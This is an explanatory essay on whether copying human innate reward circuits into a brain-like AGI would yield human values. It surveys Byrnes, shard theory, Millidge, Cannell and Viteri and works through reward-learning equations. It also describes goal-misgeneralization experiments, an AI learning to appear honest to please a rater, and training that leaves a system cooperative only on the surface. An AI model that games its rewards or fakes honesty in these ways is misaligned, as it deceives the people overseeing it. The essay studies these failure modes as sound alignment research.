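# Would Human Innate Rewards Give an AI Human Values if It Grew Up Differently?

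## What does it mean to give an AI human innate rewards?

Innate rewards are signals in the brain that mark some experiences as good and others as bad without any teaching. Sugar tastes pleasant to a newborn, and a burn hurts the first time. People also seem to have social rewards, which underlie compassion, pride, shame and the wish to fit in, though scientists understand these much less well than hunger. A small group of neuroscientists and AI safety researchers want to work out how the brain computes such signals and build similar ones into an AI. They hope the AI would then come to care about people roughly as people care about each other.

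The idea mainly concerns brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence), a system that could do the full range of intellectual work that people do, using learning methods similar to the brain's. These include reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and does more of whatever brought reward. Nobody has built a brain-like AGI. If somebody does, it will probably have no human body and no childhood in a human family, and it may think much faster than a person and never grow old. Whether human rewards would give it human values depends on how much of what people care about comes from the rewards and how much from the lives they lead.

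### Rewards, drives and values

Suppose a grandmother gives her hungry four-year-old granddaughter some lentil soup. As the girl eats, her brain produces reward. Her *reward function* is the rule that determines how much reward she receives at each moment. Her genes supplied the part that rewards eating when hungry, and such a part is called an *innate drive*. A second drive may also be involved, because the girl likes her grandmother to be pleased with her, and asking for more soup pleases her grandmother.

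Thirty years later she makes that soup every winter. She crosses town for the right lentils, minds when her own children leave it, and cooks it even when she isn't hungry. The soup has become a *value*, meaning something a person (or an AI) has come to care about and act for. She learned this value partly from reward, but it is distinct from the reward. Her genome contains nothing about lentils, and a child with the same drives in another country might grow up to feel this way about rice porridge, or might never take to cooking. The difference comes from *upbringing*, meaning all the experience that shapes someone, including experience of their body, surroundings, companions and culture. An AI's upbringing would include its training data.

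Engineers who copied the girl's innate drives would copy the rules that made it rewarding to eat when hungry and to please her grandmother, but not her experience with the soup. Those drives also reward her own meals and her own good standing, so an AI with the same rules would find it rewarding when people liked the AI. That is different from wanting people to be well.

The brain's reward function is more complicated than this example suggests. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a technical roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, lists several ways it differs from the simpler ones used in most reinforcement learning. It has many components, including food, sleep, affection and parental care. Many of these are homeostatic, so a third bowl of food is less rewarding than the first, and a fourth may be unpleasant. The function also changes with age and social setting, even within one person.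 Anyone who wants to give an AI the human reward function therefore has to decide whether to copy a toddler's, a teenager's, a parent's, or the full sequence of changes between them.

### The two parts of the brain

Most recent discussion of the idea relies on a picture of the brain from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), which summarises his revised essay series, traces all human desires to a reward function centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, small structures deep in the brain. Byrnes calls them the Steering Subsystem. The cortex, striatum, cerebellum and related areas form the Learning Subsystem, which he estimates takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. Its output is more or less random at first, and it learns concepts, predictions and plans from experience.

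Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who once worked at Google DeepMind, describes the brain in the magazine Asterisk as containing both a learner and a teacher that rewards it. Squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive one another because their teachers differ, even though the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure. The teacher couldn't simply reward survival and reproduction, because those come far too late to guide a young animal. Evolution therefore built many intermediate rewards, such as those for play, exploration and bonding.

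Byrnes has several reasons for placing even lofty motives in the Steering Subsystem. If a programmer permanently sets the reward of MuZero, a game-playing program, to zero, the program makes random moves forever and never develops a motive like justice. Researchers have also found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that coordinate aggression, and others that coordinate parenting and sociability. The MuZero argument shows that a learner of this sort needs a reward from somewhere, but not where the human reward is located. The rodent findings are more direct evidence about that, but Byrnes is extrapolating a long way when he goes from mouse parenting to a human sense of justice.

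Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker reject the premise that the cortex learns from scratch. They hold that evolution gave it specialised abilities. If they are right, an AI with a copied Steering Subsystem and a blank learner would start without some of what humans inherit.

The theory must also explain how innate drives come to respond to learned concepts. Speaking to Dwarkesh Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* in December 2025, Marblestone imagined his embarrassment if the AI researcher Yann LeCun heard him misdescribe LeCun's work. The shame is innate, but the genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent LeCun or podcasts. Connecting a learned, unlabelled concept to the fixed circuit that should respond to it is the problem of *symbol grounding*, which Byrnes makes the central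 difficulty of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). An AI with human drives would need a solution too, because without one its drive towards compassion would not be connected to any of the concepts it learned.

### What the researchers propose

In their 2024 roadmap, Mineault and colleagues follow a common practice in machine learning and divide a learning system into an architecture, a learning rule and a loss function. The loss function measures the error or success that training tries to improve, and a reward function plays the same part in reinforcement learning. The architecture and learning rule depend heavily on the hardware, but the loss function is easier to transfer from neurons to chips. They therefore suggest inferring the brain's loss and reward functions, screening them, and giving AI systems the useful ones while leaving out those behind aggression and power-seeking.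 They illustrate the benefit with the thought experiment of an AI that turns the whole world into paperclips. An AI with homeostatic drives would find each additional paperclip less rewarding, and one with prosocial drives would dislike the suffering involved. They don't want an exact copy of human motivation, partly because two parties that compete for the same niche tend to come into conflict.

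Inferring these functions is hard. One method trains artificial networks on different objectives and checks which network's internal activity best matches brain recordings. For vision, scores on nine such comparisons have stayed flat for about six years. For language, researchers found that a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted English speakers' brain responses to podcasts equally well. A close match is therefore weak evidence of which objective the brain pursues.

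A second method uses dopamine neurons, which appear to report the gap between expected and actual reward. In the standard model this prediction error is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward just received, V is the total future reward the animal expects from a given situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. An experimenter who could measure δ and estimate both V terms could rearrange the equation and recover r. In practice dopamine neurons carry a mixture of signals that shift with the animal's internal state. A third method, inverse reinforcement learning, works back from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it, but many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and the technique copes badly with complicated settings. The roadmap also concedes that scientists know comparatively little about the rewards behind social instincts, affection and parental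 care. Those are the ones the plan most needs.

Marblestone and Andrew Payne want to look at the circuits directly. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, a proposal for the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, they ask the US Congress for $150 million over five years to produce five connectomes, which are complete wiring diagrams of a brain with its cells and synapses labelled. The brains would come from a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole (which forms lasting pairs), a territorial tree shrew and a naked mole-rat (which lives in highly cooperative colonies). Existing maps of mammal brains cover small pieces of cortex and omit the deep structures that issue rewards. Comparing species with contrasting social lives should help show which circuits go with which instincts. The plan also includes a public event at which AI researchers would search the maps for steering circuits.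 The wiring diagrams would add a lot to present knowledge of the drives, but much less to knowledge of what those drives turn into when the animal's life changes.

Byrnes's own plan is the most specific about what to install. His social-instinct AI would have reward functions modelled on the human drives behind compassion, pride and norm-following. In *Social drives 1* he splits the relevant circuit into four streams of reward, among them Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, which concern other people's feelings in general and their feelings about oneself. Designers would then edit the set. Byrnes thinks the circuit behind spite is separable from the one behind compassion for friends, so that a designer could turn the first down to zero and the second up past anything found in people. He expects side effects, and allows that some good and bad drives may be impossible to pull apart. (Geoffrey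 Hinton's talk of maternal instincts for AI belongs to the same family of ideas.)

General intelligence evidently doesn't require the usual human social drives, so a developer who wants only a capable machine has no need to include them. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can master science and carry out elaborate plans with social drives very unlike most people's. His rough plan is to combine suitable social drives with suitable life experience to produce an AGI with prosocial goals. The life experience is as uncertain as the drives. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, where he tries to apply the plan to AGI, he describes his new ideas as "in great need of more scrutiny".

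### Two arguments for safety

Byrnes distinguishes two ways of arguing that a social-instinct AI would behave well. The easy argument has a simple form:

Premise 1: The AI falls within the human range in every respect.

Premise 2: People within that range behave in ways that are already familiar.

Conclusion: What is true of people's behaviour is true of the AI's.

If the first premise held, nobody would need to know why people turn out as they do. The conclusion is only that the AI would be about as good as people are, and people can do a great deal of harm.

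The hard argument first requires understanding how innate drives and life experience combine to form moral intuitions. Designers could then work out which features of each have which effects, and choose an AI's drives and upbringing accordingly. Byrnes compares the missing knowledge to a whole textbook that nobody has written.

He thinks only the hard argument is available, because the first premise of the easy one is almost certainly false. The AI is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community. Its copy of the drives will be incomplete; he suggests we can realistically hope to understand the fifth of the circuitry that accounts for most human social behaviour. The AI might also have ten times as many simulated neurons as a human brain can hold. Editing the drives would make it differ from humans even more. An AI with no capacity for spite and more compassion than any saint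 might be a fine thing, but no such person has ever lived, so we can't use evidence from humans to show that it would be.

An AI within the human range in nearly every respect would be nearly as safe a bet only if the remaining differences mattered little. Judging whether they do requires already knowing something about how drives and experience interact, which is the subject of the hard argument. Byrnes expects laboratory tests and inspection of the AI's internal workings to help, but doubts they would be enough.

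Still, the hard argument can be made one feature at a time. If people with very unusual bodies turn out to have ordinary values, that is some reason to worry less about differences in the body, and the same goes for any other feature that varies widely across human lives.

### How the AI's life would differ

| | Most people | A brain-like AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Hunger, pain, touch, tiredness | Perhaps none, or a robotic or virtual one |
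| Surroundings | Homes, streets, weather, physical danger | Software, data centres, simulated worlds |
| Companions | Parents, then peers of similar ability | Engineers, users, perhaps copies of itself |
| Speed | The same pace as everyone nearby | Possibly a thousand times faster |
| Training data | What one person sees, hears and does | Whatever developers supply, then whatever it meets in the world |
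| Lifespan | Decades, with ageing and death | No fixed limit |
| Power | Close to that of neighbours, whose help everyone needs | Possibly far beyond any person's |

Byrnes guesses that a simulated brain could run a thousand times faster than a living one and pass through twenty years of experience in about a week. He reasons that computer chips switch about ten million times faster than neurons, and allows for engineers being ten thousand times worse than the brain at running its processes in parallel. He stresses that the true figure could be much lower or higher.

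Developers could narrow some of these gaps. Byrnes sees no obstacle in principle to a virtual body, or even virtual hormones, if intelligence turned out to require them. Speed and power are harder to give up, because they are much of the reason for building such a system. Developers also control only the early part of the upbringing, because a brain-like AGI would keep learning from the world after its release, as people do after they leave home.

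### Why language models are a different case

Today's chatbots discuss kindness fluently and are usually polite, although nobody had to reverse-engineer human innate rewards to build them. They got much of their human likeness from human writing. A large language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and a model trained on many apologies will produce one where a person would. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that the competent behaviour of language models comes largely from this kind of imitation, whereas in brains and brain-like AGI it comes entirely from reinforcement learning. A brain-like AGI could learn a good deal about apologies by watching people apologise, but it would start making them only if its reward function gave it some reason to, either directly or through what it had already learned to want.

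After the first stage of training, developers do train language models with rewards, often based on people's ratings of the answers. Rewarding a model for pleasing a rater is different from giving it the reward function the rater was born with. Marblestone and Payne argue in their IFP proposal that such training shapes outward behaviour but seems to leave a system's internal drives unchanged, and they compare the result to a sociopath who passes for cooperative.

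For these reasons, a chatbot's behavior, good or bad, is weak evidence about whether human drives would work in a brain-like AGI. How much the proposal matters depends on which kind of system becomes dominant. Byrnes expects language models to fall short of full general intelligence and developers to move to something closer to the brain's design. Many AI researchers disagree, and Marblestone accepts in Asterisk that if they are right, Byrnes's model of the brain is of little use to AI safety. He adds that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not apply to an artificial superintelligence.

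## How does a reward signal turn into a value?

A three-year-old breaks her biscuit and gives half to another child. Her father smiles and praises her, and her brain produces reward. For sharing to become one of her values, her brain has to change so that sharing is more attractive next time. Reinforcement learning has a simple rule for this kind of change.

### Learning from a single reward

The child starts with a prediction. Let Q stand for the reward she expects from sharing, and r for the reward she actually gets. The difference, r − Q, is her surprise. It is positive when sharing goes better than she expected and negative when it goes worse. (This is a simpler form of the prediction error δ, without the terms for later rewards.) She then moves her prediction part of the way towards what happened:

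Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The arrow means the result on the right replaces the old Q. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience shifts the prediction. At α = 1, only the latest experience would count, and at α = 0, she would learn nothing.

The equation leaves out *credit assignment*, the process by which the brain settles what gets credit for a reward. When the reward came, the child was sharing, but she was also sitting near her father, wearing new shoes and talking about dogs, and her brain has to settle which of these to credit. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. The same reward might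 make one person fonder of joking, if their brain mostly credited the joke, and another fonder of the friend, if their brain credited the visit.

### The same reward in two communities

Suppose two children have identical reward functions, which give 1 when somebody approves of what they did and 0 otherwise. Both start with Q = 0 for sharing and α = 0.1. One grows up in community A, where adults approve of sharing 90% of the time, and the other in community B, where adults approve of it 20% of the time.

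The first time the child in A wins approval, her prediction rises from 0 to 0.1. A second success takes it to 0.19. If nobody notices the third time, it slips back to 0.171. Individual children will have different luck, but on average each occasion closes a tenth of the gap between Q and the local rate of approval, p. After n occasions the expected prediction is therefore

Q = p[1 − (1 − α)ⁿ].

| Times shared | Expected Q in community A | Expected Q in community B |
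|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Now let both children choose, after 20 occasions, between sharing a biscuit and keeping it, and suppose each expects a reward of 0.5 from keeping it. If they take the option with the higher prediction, the child in A shares and the child in B doesn't. (Adults would have had to get them sharing in the first place. A child who expected 0.5 from keeping the biscuit and 0 from sharing would never have tried it.)

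The child in A can unlearn what she has learned. If her family moves to B, her prediction will on average fall below 0.5 by the seventh time she shares there, and she will stop. After that she gets no new evidence about sharing, so she won't find out if her neighbours later start to approve of it.

Real communities seem to work partly this way. Cadenas (2023), in *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, argues that approval and disapproval have acted as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history, starting the process by which norms spread. A norm here is only a regularity in behaviour, which is much weaker than a value. Q is likewise only a forecast of reward. A child could have a Q of 0.79, share whenever an adult is watching, and not care at all whether the other child is hungry. Researchers disagree about what more it takes for her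 to care, and their views on this affect what they expect of an AI.

### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two AI alignment researchers, proposed shard theory in 2022. A *shard* is an influence on someone's decisions that past rewards built and particular situations activate. Seeing the friend smile many times produces something like a friendship shard, which makes a person more likely to think of calling the friend on a free evening. In this theory, a person's values are a large collection of shards, which often conflict.

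Pope explained the idea on the podcast AXRP in June 2023. He considers someone who wants to be fit and therefore hides the Oreos. If she weighed Oreos against fitness on one fixed scale, hiding them would be pointless, because she would make the same choice with the packet in view. Hiding them makes sense if seeing an Oreo activates one shard and thinking about her health activates another. While she is thinking about her health, she can hide the packet so that the first shard stays inactive. A value can therefore help to preserve itself by leading a person to avoid situations that would weaken it. The simple update rule does not account for this.

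Pope also denies that people aim at reward. Reward shaped their thinking in the past, but few would want brain surgery that convinced them everything was fine. He imagines a person whose deepest wish is for more geese. If she tried to protect that wish by always pursuing the most rewarding experience, she might take a lot of cocaine, which wouldn't increase the number of geese.

Shard theory implies that an AI would have a patchwork of values that depend on the situation and reflect the rewards it actually received. An AI with human drives and a strange upbringing could therefore acquire strange values. Pope is still optimistic because he thinks developers only need an AI that wants to go on being good, which he expects to be much easier to learn than every human value. He also sees little need to copy human childhoods, since language models already learn by predicting data and then from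 rewards, which he regards as close to what the brain does. He accepts that the theory can't rule out an evil AI, because some people are evil and the theory is supposed to cover them too.

The evidence for the theory is modest. Turner's group trained a small program to run mazes and found two context-dependent influences in it, one towards nearby cheese and one towards the corner where the cheese had always been. Pope also points out that people don't generally fear tall sunflowers, as one would expect if no innate circuit penalises being near them. He concedes that most of the theory's successes, including this one, explain things already known. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has criticised the theory for neglecting the heritability of people's values, which is the share of the variation in those values that is associated with genetic differences.

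### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes agrees with much of shard theory, but says more about which rewards are innate and what makes a value last. In *Social drives 1* he defines a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good as an end in itself. The concept can be world peace or a nap. Because the brain never stops learning, it soon unlearns any desire that doesn't capture a lasting pattern in the reward function.

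Genes can build a circuit that reacts to a large spider in view, but not one that directly detects a spider you merely know about. If the penalty came only from the first circuit, you would learn that shutting your eyes stops it. Byrnes thinks that learned predictors also feed into the reward function, so that the thought of the hidden spider brings a real penalty. The same mechanism lets you feel bad about a friend's illness when the friend is in another country, or feel pleased when you realise that a puzzling remark an hour ago was a compliment.

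If Byrnes is right, two AIs with the same copy of the human reward function may still get different rewards from the same event. In the example of the two communities, experience changed Q while the rule for r stayed fixed, but on his account experience also changes part of what triggers r.

*Sympathy Reward* is the reward of thinking that someone you like feels good, and the penalty when they feel bad. It makes people want to help their friends, and Byrnes thinks it is a large part of why a principle like preventing suffering appeals to anyone. It can also make people look away, since ignoring a suffering friend ends the unpleasant feeling too. *Approval Reward* covers the special case in which the other person is thinking about you. It is the reward of thinking that someone you like or admire feels good about you, and it leads people to seek credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of those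 they admire. (The other two streams in his scheme reward the suffering of enemies and picking fights with them.)

Someone who only imagines how she would look to her friends still gets a fainter version of Approval Reward, and Byrnes guesses that a typical person might do this ten thousand times a day. He traces pride and self-image to this habit. It would also explain how the child who shares for her father's praise could later share when nobody is there to praise her, because she likes being the sort of person who shares.

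In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers what each reward would do in a very capable AI. Sympathy Reward alone would make the AI want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, and it might strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip. Approval Reward should push against this, because it leads to respect for other people's preferences and pride in following norms. Byrnes reasons that Sympathy Reward must have some strength at which it matters without overwhelming everything else, but he doesn't know what that strength is. He also finds the combined effects of the two rewards harder to predict than the effects of either alone.

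### Two routes to pride

An AI with Approval Reward could take pride in honesty, or in something useless or harmful. Byrnes describes two ways people come to take pride in something, and illustrates them with the example of Bob, who becomes a wine connoisseur.

In the *person-first* route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities admire people who know about wine. He talks about wine, sees that they are pleased with him, and gets Approval Reward. Later he only has to imagine their reaction to get the reward, and knowing about wine becomes part of how he sees himself.

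In the *desire-first* route, Bob already loves drinking wine. When he meets another enthusiast, he gets excited and starts to admire them. Approval Reward then makes him proud of being the kind of person they would admire. Byrnes suspects that some kind of cross-talk between Bob's thoughts about his own pleasure and his thoughts about other people's also contributes. Byrnes used to explain this by saying that people mistakenly assume others share their tastes, but he now leans towards an explanation without a false belief. The difference matters for an AI because a very intelligent system would soon correct a false belief and might lose its pride as a result.

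The person-first route depends heavily on the AI's companions. Developers could choose whose approval an AI cared about, but they would have much less control over how it won that approval. Suppose they chose Hugh, a man who likes honesty. Honest answers would please him, but so would answers that only seem honest. Byrnes expects an AI to learn the appearance of honesty more easily than honesty itself, because the appearance is what predicts Hugh's immediate reaction. The update rule would then credit the reward to seeming honest rather than to being honest.

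He therefore prefers the desire-first route. An AI that innately dislikes confusion and delights in understanding might come to admire clear, truthful people and take pride in being one of them. Its honesty would then depend less on pleasing a particular person, although it would still need some experience of people worth admiring. Byrnes's main example of this route is himself, and he thinks many others who do good work in AI safety have a similar temperament, but this is thin evidence for a general mechanism. He also remarks that nobody who knew about algorithms but not about humans would propose such a convoluted plan, and he sees this as a reason for both worry and hope.

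### Values as concepts learned through language

Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, gives culture a larger role. Influenced by Byrnes and shard theory, he agrees that the brain learns from innate rewards, but he thinks those rewards have little influence on most of what people in rich countries do. Hunger and cold strongly shape what people learn when food and shelter are scarce, but they give a well-fed office worker hardly any guidance on whether to report a colleague's fraud.

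Instead, on Millidge's account, she falls back on what she has learned a person *should* do. Her cortex learned concepts such as loyalty and fairness mainly by predicting language, much as a language model does. People talk about these concepts constantly and use them to judge one another, so they become prominent in her picture of the world. Parents and friends also reward her for acting on them, so she comes to associate them with emotion. Habits of thought then form around these concepts, and can persist after she has stopped believing in the ideas that produced them.

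The emotional charge can spread from one concept to another by association. Someone who likes policy X and keeps hearing it mentioned alongside policy Y may come to like Y, even if the two have no logical connection. Millidge thinks this is how propaganda works and why people's political opinions come in bundles. In the same way, two children with the same drives who were praised for the same acts could still end up with different values if the people around them mentioned different ideas together.

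On Millidge's view, an AI that learned from human writing should form human-like concepts of value without much help. He is least certain about the next step, using reinforcement learning to make the AI reliably pursue those concepts. If that worked, developers would still have to make sure the result holds up against an intelligent system looking for ways around it. He doesn't think the AI would need all the human drives. People's drives often conflict with the values they profess, and an AI without those drives might live up to those values better than people do. Millidge calls the theory speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

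### Does human data do most of the work?

Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI and the brain, goes further. He thinks the brain's main learning signal is something close to curiosity and *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions affect what happens next. A toddler flicking a light switch on and off gains a little empowerment, and so does a teenager who learns how to influence her friends. Cannell sees the pursuit of status as one form of seeking empowerment. Hunger and thirst are soon satisfied, so they can't explain much of what people learn. He thinks any capable agent would have a similar learning signal, so he expects an AI raised on human data to acquire goals within the wide range that humans have, and he thinks truly alien values would require an alien cultural history.

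Cannell makes an exception for empathy. He thinks altruism has its own innate component, and that developers would have to build something like it into an AI. He therefore disagrees with Byrnes less than it first appears. Byrnes thinks that without an innate drive to pay attention to people, a curious AI might spend forever studying the colours of pebbles. Cannell replies that infants are surrounded by human speech, and that an ordinary learning system will pick up on it.

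Byrnes and Cannell also differ over status. In comments on his 2025 essay *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes explains why evolution might have made approval rewarding in itself. People who can't feel pain are often careless about injuries, even when they know the consequences, because planning alone doesn't motivate them enough. People may likewise have needed a direct reward to seek approval. Byrnes doesn't expect a powerful AI to need one, because it could plan well enough to seek approval only when that was useful. If Cannell is right that status-seeking comes from empowerment, an AI might develop ambition that looks human but take no pride in its own honesty.

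In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Scott Viteri argues that a capable enough AI's upbringing, meaning its training data and training procedure, matters more than its hardware, architecture and learning algorithm. He thinks minds that work well tend to converge on similar concepts and values. If octopuses had invented modern AI, he expects they would have reasonably human values, because they would first have had to learn to cooperate on a vast scale. He admits that he hasn't yet shown that large-scale cooperation and human values go together, and he fears that an AI could become powerful before it becomes wise.

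In the discussion of Viteri's essay, Byrnes replies by imagining AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing itself, placed in a loving family's home. It wanders until it finds a chess board, plays itself for ten years, and ends up with excellent intuitions about chess and no human values. Viteri objects that this isn't the kind of AI he has in mind, and that programmers can shape how a system learns without intervening much. But Byrnes has shown that a home and a family don't amount to a human upbringing unless something in the learner makes it respond to them. The two communities taught different lessons only because both children found approval rewarding. The example doesn't settle how much of the human reward function an AI would need.

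### Where the accounts disagree

These writers all hold that people learn their values rather than inherit a list of them in their genes, and most think reward plays a part in that learning. Their disagreements are easier to see in two hypothetical AIs, one with human drives but no human culture, and one with plenty of human company and writing but no social drives. The entries below give what each account implies about these AIs.

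| | Human drives, no human culture | Human company and writing, no social drives |
|---|---|---|
| Shard theory | Values that fit its own history of rewards, perhaps unlike anyone's | Depends on what else developers reward; good values are possible |
| Byrnes | Some pull towards sympathy and pride, with uncertain results | Understands human values but doesn't care about people |
| Millidge | Lacks most human concepts of value | Has the concepts, and acts on them if developers tie reward to them |
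| Cannell | Goals drawn from whatever culture it does have | Many human-like goals, but no built-in concern for others |

Testing the second AI would be more informative. If it treated people well when nothing else rewarded it for doing so, Byrnes would be wrong about the need for social drives. Today's language models can't provide this test, because they learn considerate behaviour directly by imitation. The closest human cases may be sociopaths, whom Byrnes believes to have very weak Sympathy and Approval Reward. They grow up with language, parents and moral instruction, and often understand honour and fairness well but aren't motivated by them. This is a problem for anyone who thinks human data is enough, though less so for Millidge, who requires a link to reward. Byrnes's claim that sociopaths have weak social rewards is still a hypothesis.

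Another experiment would test what maintains a value after a learner acquires it. Under the simple update rule, the child from community A who had reached 0.79 would fall to about 0.10 after sharing another 20 times without any approval. Byrnes would expect the value to last longer, because imagined approval would still reward her, but to change eventually if that stopped too. Millidge would expect some habits of thought to outlast the reward, and Pope would expect her to avoid situations that might change her. Nobody can switch off a child's imagined approval, but engineers could set the whole approval term to zero in a brain-like AGI and see how long its pride in honesty lasted.

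## Have AI systems trained on the same reward ended up with different values?

Engineers can train the same program more than once with the same reward function, change what it experiences each time, and compare the goals it ends up with, which nobody can do with a child. Several groups have done this or something close to it. None of them used a human reward function, because nobody can yet write one down. Their results are therefore evidence about how rewards turn into goals in general, and only indirectly about what human drives would do in an AI.

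### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it from pixels. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agents trained on 100,000 different levels and became good at the game.

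The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still cleared the obstacles and avoided the enemies, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Generalisation means that what is learned in one set of situations carries over to new ones. The agents' skills carried over, but the intended goal did not.

The reward function correctly rewarded the agents for reaching the coin. But on every training level, a run that reached the coin also reached the right-hand end, so the agents could not have learned which one was rewarded from more practice on those levels. They learned to run right, which was easier because it doesn't require recognising a coin.

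Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and larger shares had a stronger effect. The agents in the 2% condition had the same reward function as the earlier ones, and their experience differed in only one level out of fifty. An agent that kept running right, finishing every level but never picking up a misplaced coin, would have lost an average of only 0.2 points per level out of a possible 10.

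In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, but during training they placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level. Their agents learned to seek it anywhere in the level, so the training didn't need to cover every position.

The maze game needed more variety in training. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, Langosco's agents learned to go to that corner, much like the program that Turner's group studied. Langosco's team then scattered the cheese over a region around the corner, and the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Nobody could have worked out from the reward function alone how much variety each game would need.

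Developers raising an AI with human drives would have to look for things that always occur together in its upbringing. A child wins approval from grandparents, teachers, friends and strangers in shops. If an AI won all its early approval from a dozen engineers who were pleased when it passed tests, then caring what people think and caring about test scores would have earned it the same reward. A few unusual cases where the two earned different rewards might be enough to teach it the difference, but the developers would have to think of those cases.

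### What the agents learned instead

In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. Langosco and colleagues then offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and found that it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had never shown whether colour or shape mattered, so the preference for colour came from the way this type of network learns. Two AIs with the same rewards and the same upbringing could therefore still differ if their learning algorithms did. This matters for any attempt to combine a copied Steering Subsystem with a learner that only resembles the cortex.

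In a third game, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It had learned to pursue keys as an end rather than as a means of opening chests. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected for having descendants and produced people who mostly care about things like food and love.

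The CoinRun agents had one part that chose their moves and another that predicted future reward, like the V in the prediction-error equation. The two parts learned different things. The predicted reward was highest beside the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it and kept going right, all 114 times it got that far. Engineers who looked only at the predictions would have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall.

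The researchers tested these agents without training them further, whereas a brain-like AGI would keep learning. Under the simple update rule, an agent that kept running to an empty wall would expect less and less reward from doing so, and might eventually try the coin. But this correction would come only after the mistakes, and only if the AI kept getting into situations that exposed them. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, describes an agent that trained on the usual levels, kept learning on new ones without any information about reward, and still ended up seeking the coin. It used an algorithm designed for this purpose, so an ordinary learner may not do the same.

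### Built-in guilt and envy

A coin is a long way from compassion. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, came closer by giving agents a simple social drive. They borrowed a formula from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, who used it to describe people's dislike of unequal outcomes. In a group of N agents, agent i receives

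Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where rᵢ is its own ordinary reward, rⱼ is another agent's, and the sums run over all the others. The α term is a penalty for having less than others, which the researchers loosely call envy. The β term is a penalty for having more, which they call guilt.

Suppose one agent out of five has 10 apples and the other four have 6 each. The first agent's guilt penalty is β/4 × 16, or 4β, and each of the others has an envy penalty of α/4 × 4, or α. The researchers got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, which would make the penalties 5 for envy and 0.2 for guilt. (In the actual games the agents compared running totals in which older apples counted for less.)

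The agents played two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples, and never grow back in a patch the agents have stripped bare. In both games, an agent could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points. Agents with neither penalty did badly in both games.

| Added penalty | Cleanup | Harvest |
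|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Large improvement; in groups of five, two agents regularly cleaned | Small improvement |
| Envy | No improvement | Large improvement, even with one envious agent in five |

Hughes and colleagues explain the pattern by what each game requires. A guilty agent in Cleanup soon learns that clearing waste produces apples for the others and so reduces its own penalty. Harvest requires restraint, and guilt gives only a noisy signal of when to stop picking. An envious agent in Harvest fines others as they take too much, and they learn to hold back. Fines don't make cleaning more attractive, so envy didn't help in Cleanup. It was also wasteful in Harvest, where the group lost a great deal to fines.

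In Harvest, envy protected a shared resource and would have been a better drive to keep than guilt, though a designer choosing drives for a safe AI would probably keep guilt and remove envy. But in a simpler game with two players in separate rooms, the same drive led agents to press a button that removed the other player's apples, although they gained nothing by it.

Guilt worked only when a large proportion of the group had it, because agents without guilt could easily exploit those with it. An AI with prosocial drives might likewise be exploited by people or AIs that lacked them.

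The experiment left out one of the hardest parts of the problem. Every agent could see every other agent's recent rewards as numbers, so the guilt circuit could work without any inference that somebody was worse off. An AI in the real world would have to infer this from words and faces, and would then face the problem of symbol grounding.

### The same training after different reading

Experiments on language models involve much richer behaviour, but these systems already imitate people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in a post on its "persona selection model" that human-like behaviour seems to be the default in AI assistants, and that it wouldn't know how to train one that wasn't human-like. Later training may therefore draw on human characters the model has already learned, which a brain-like AGI raised without much human text would lack.

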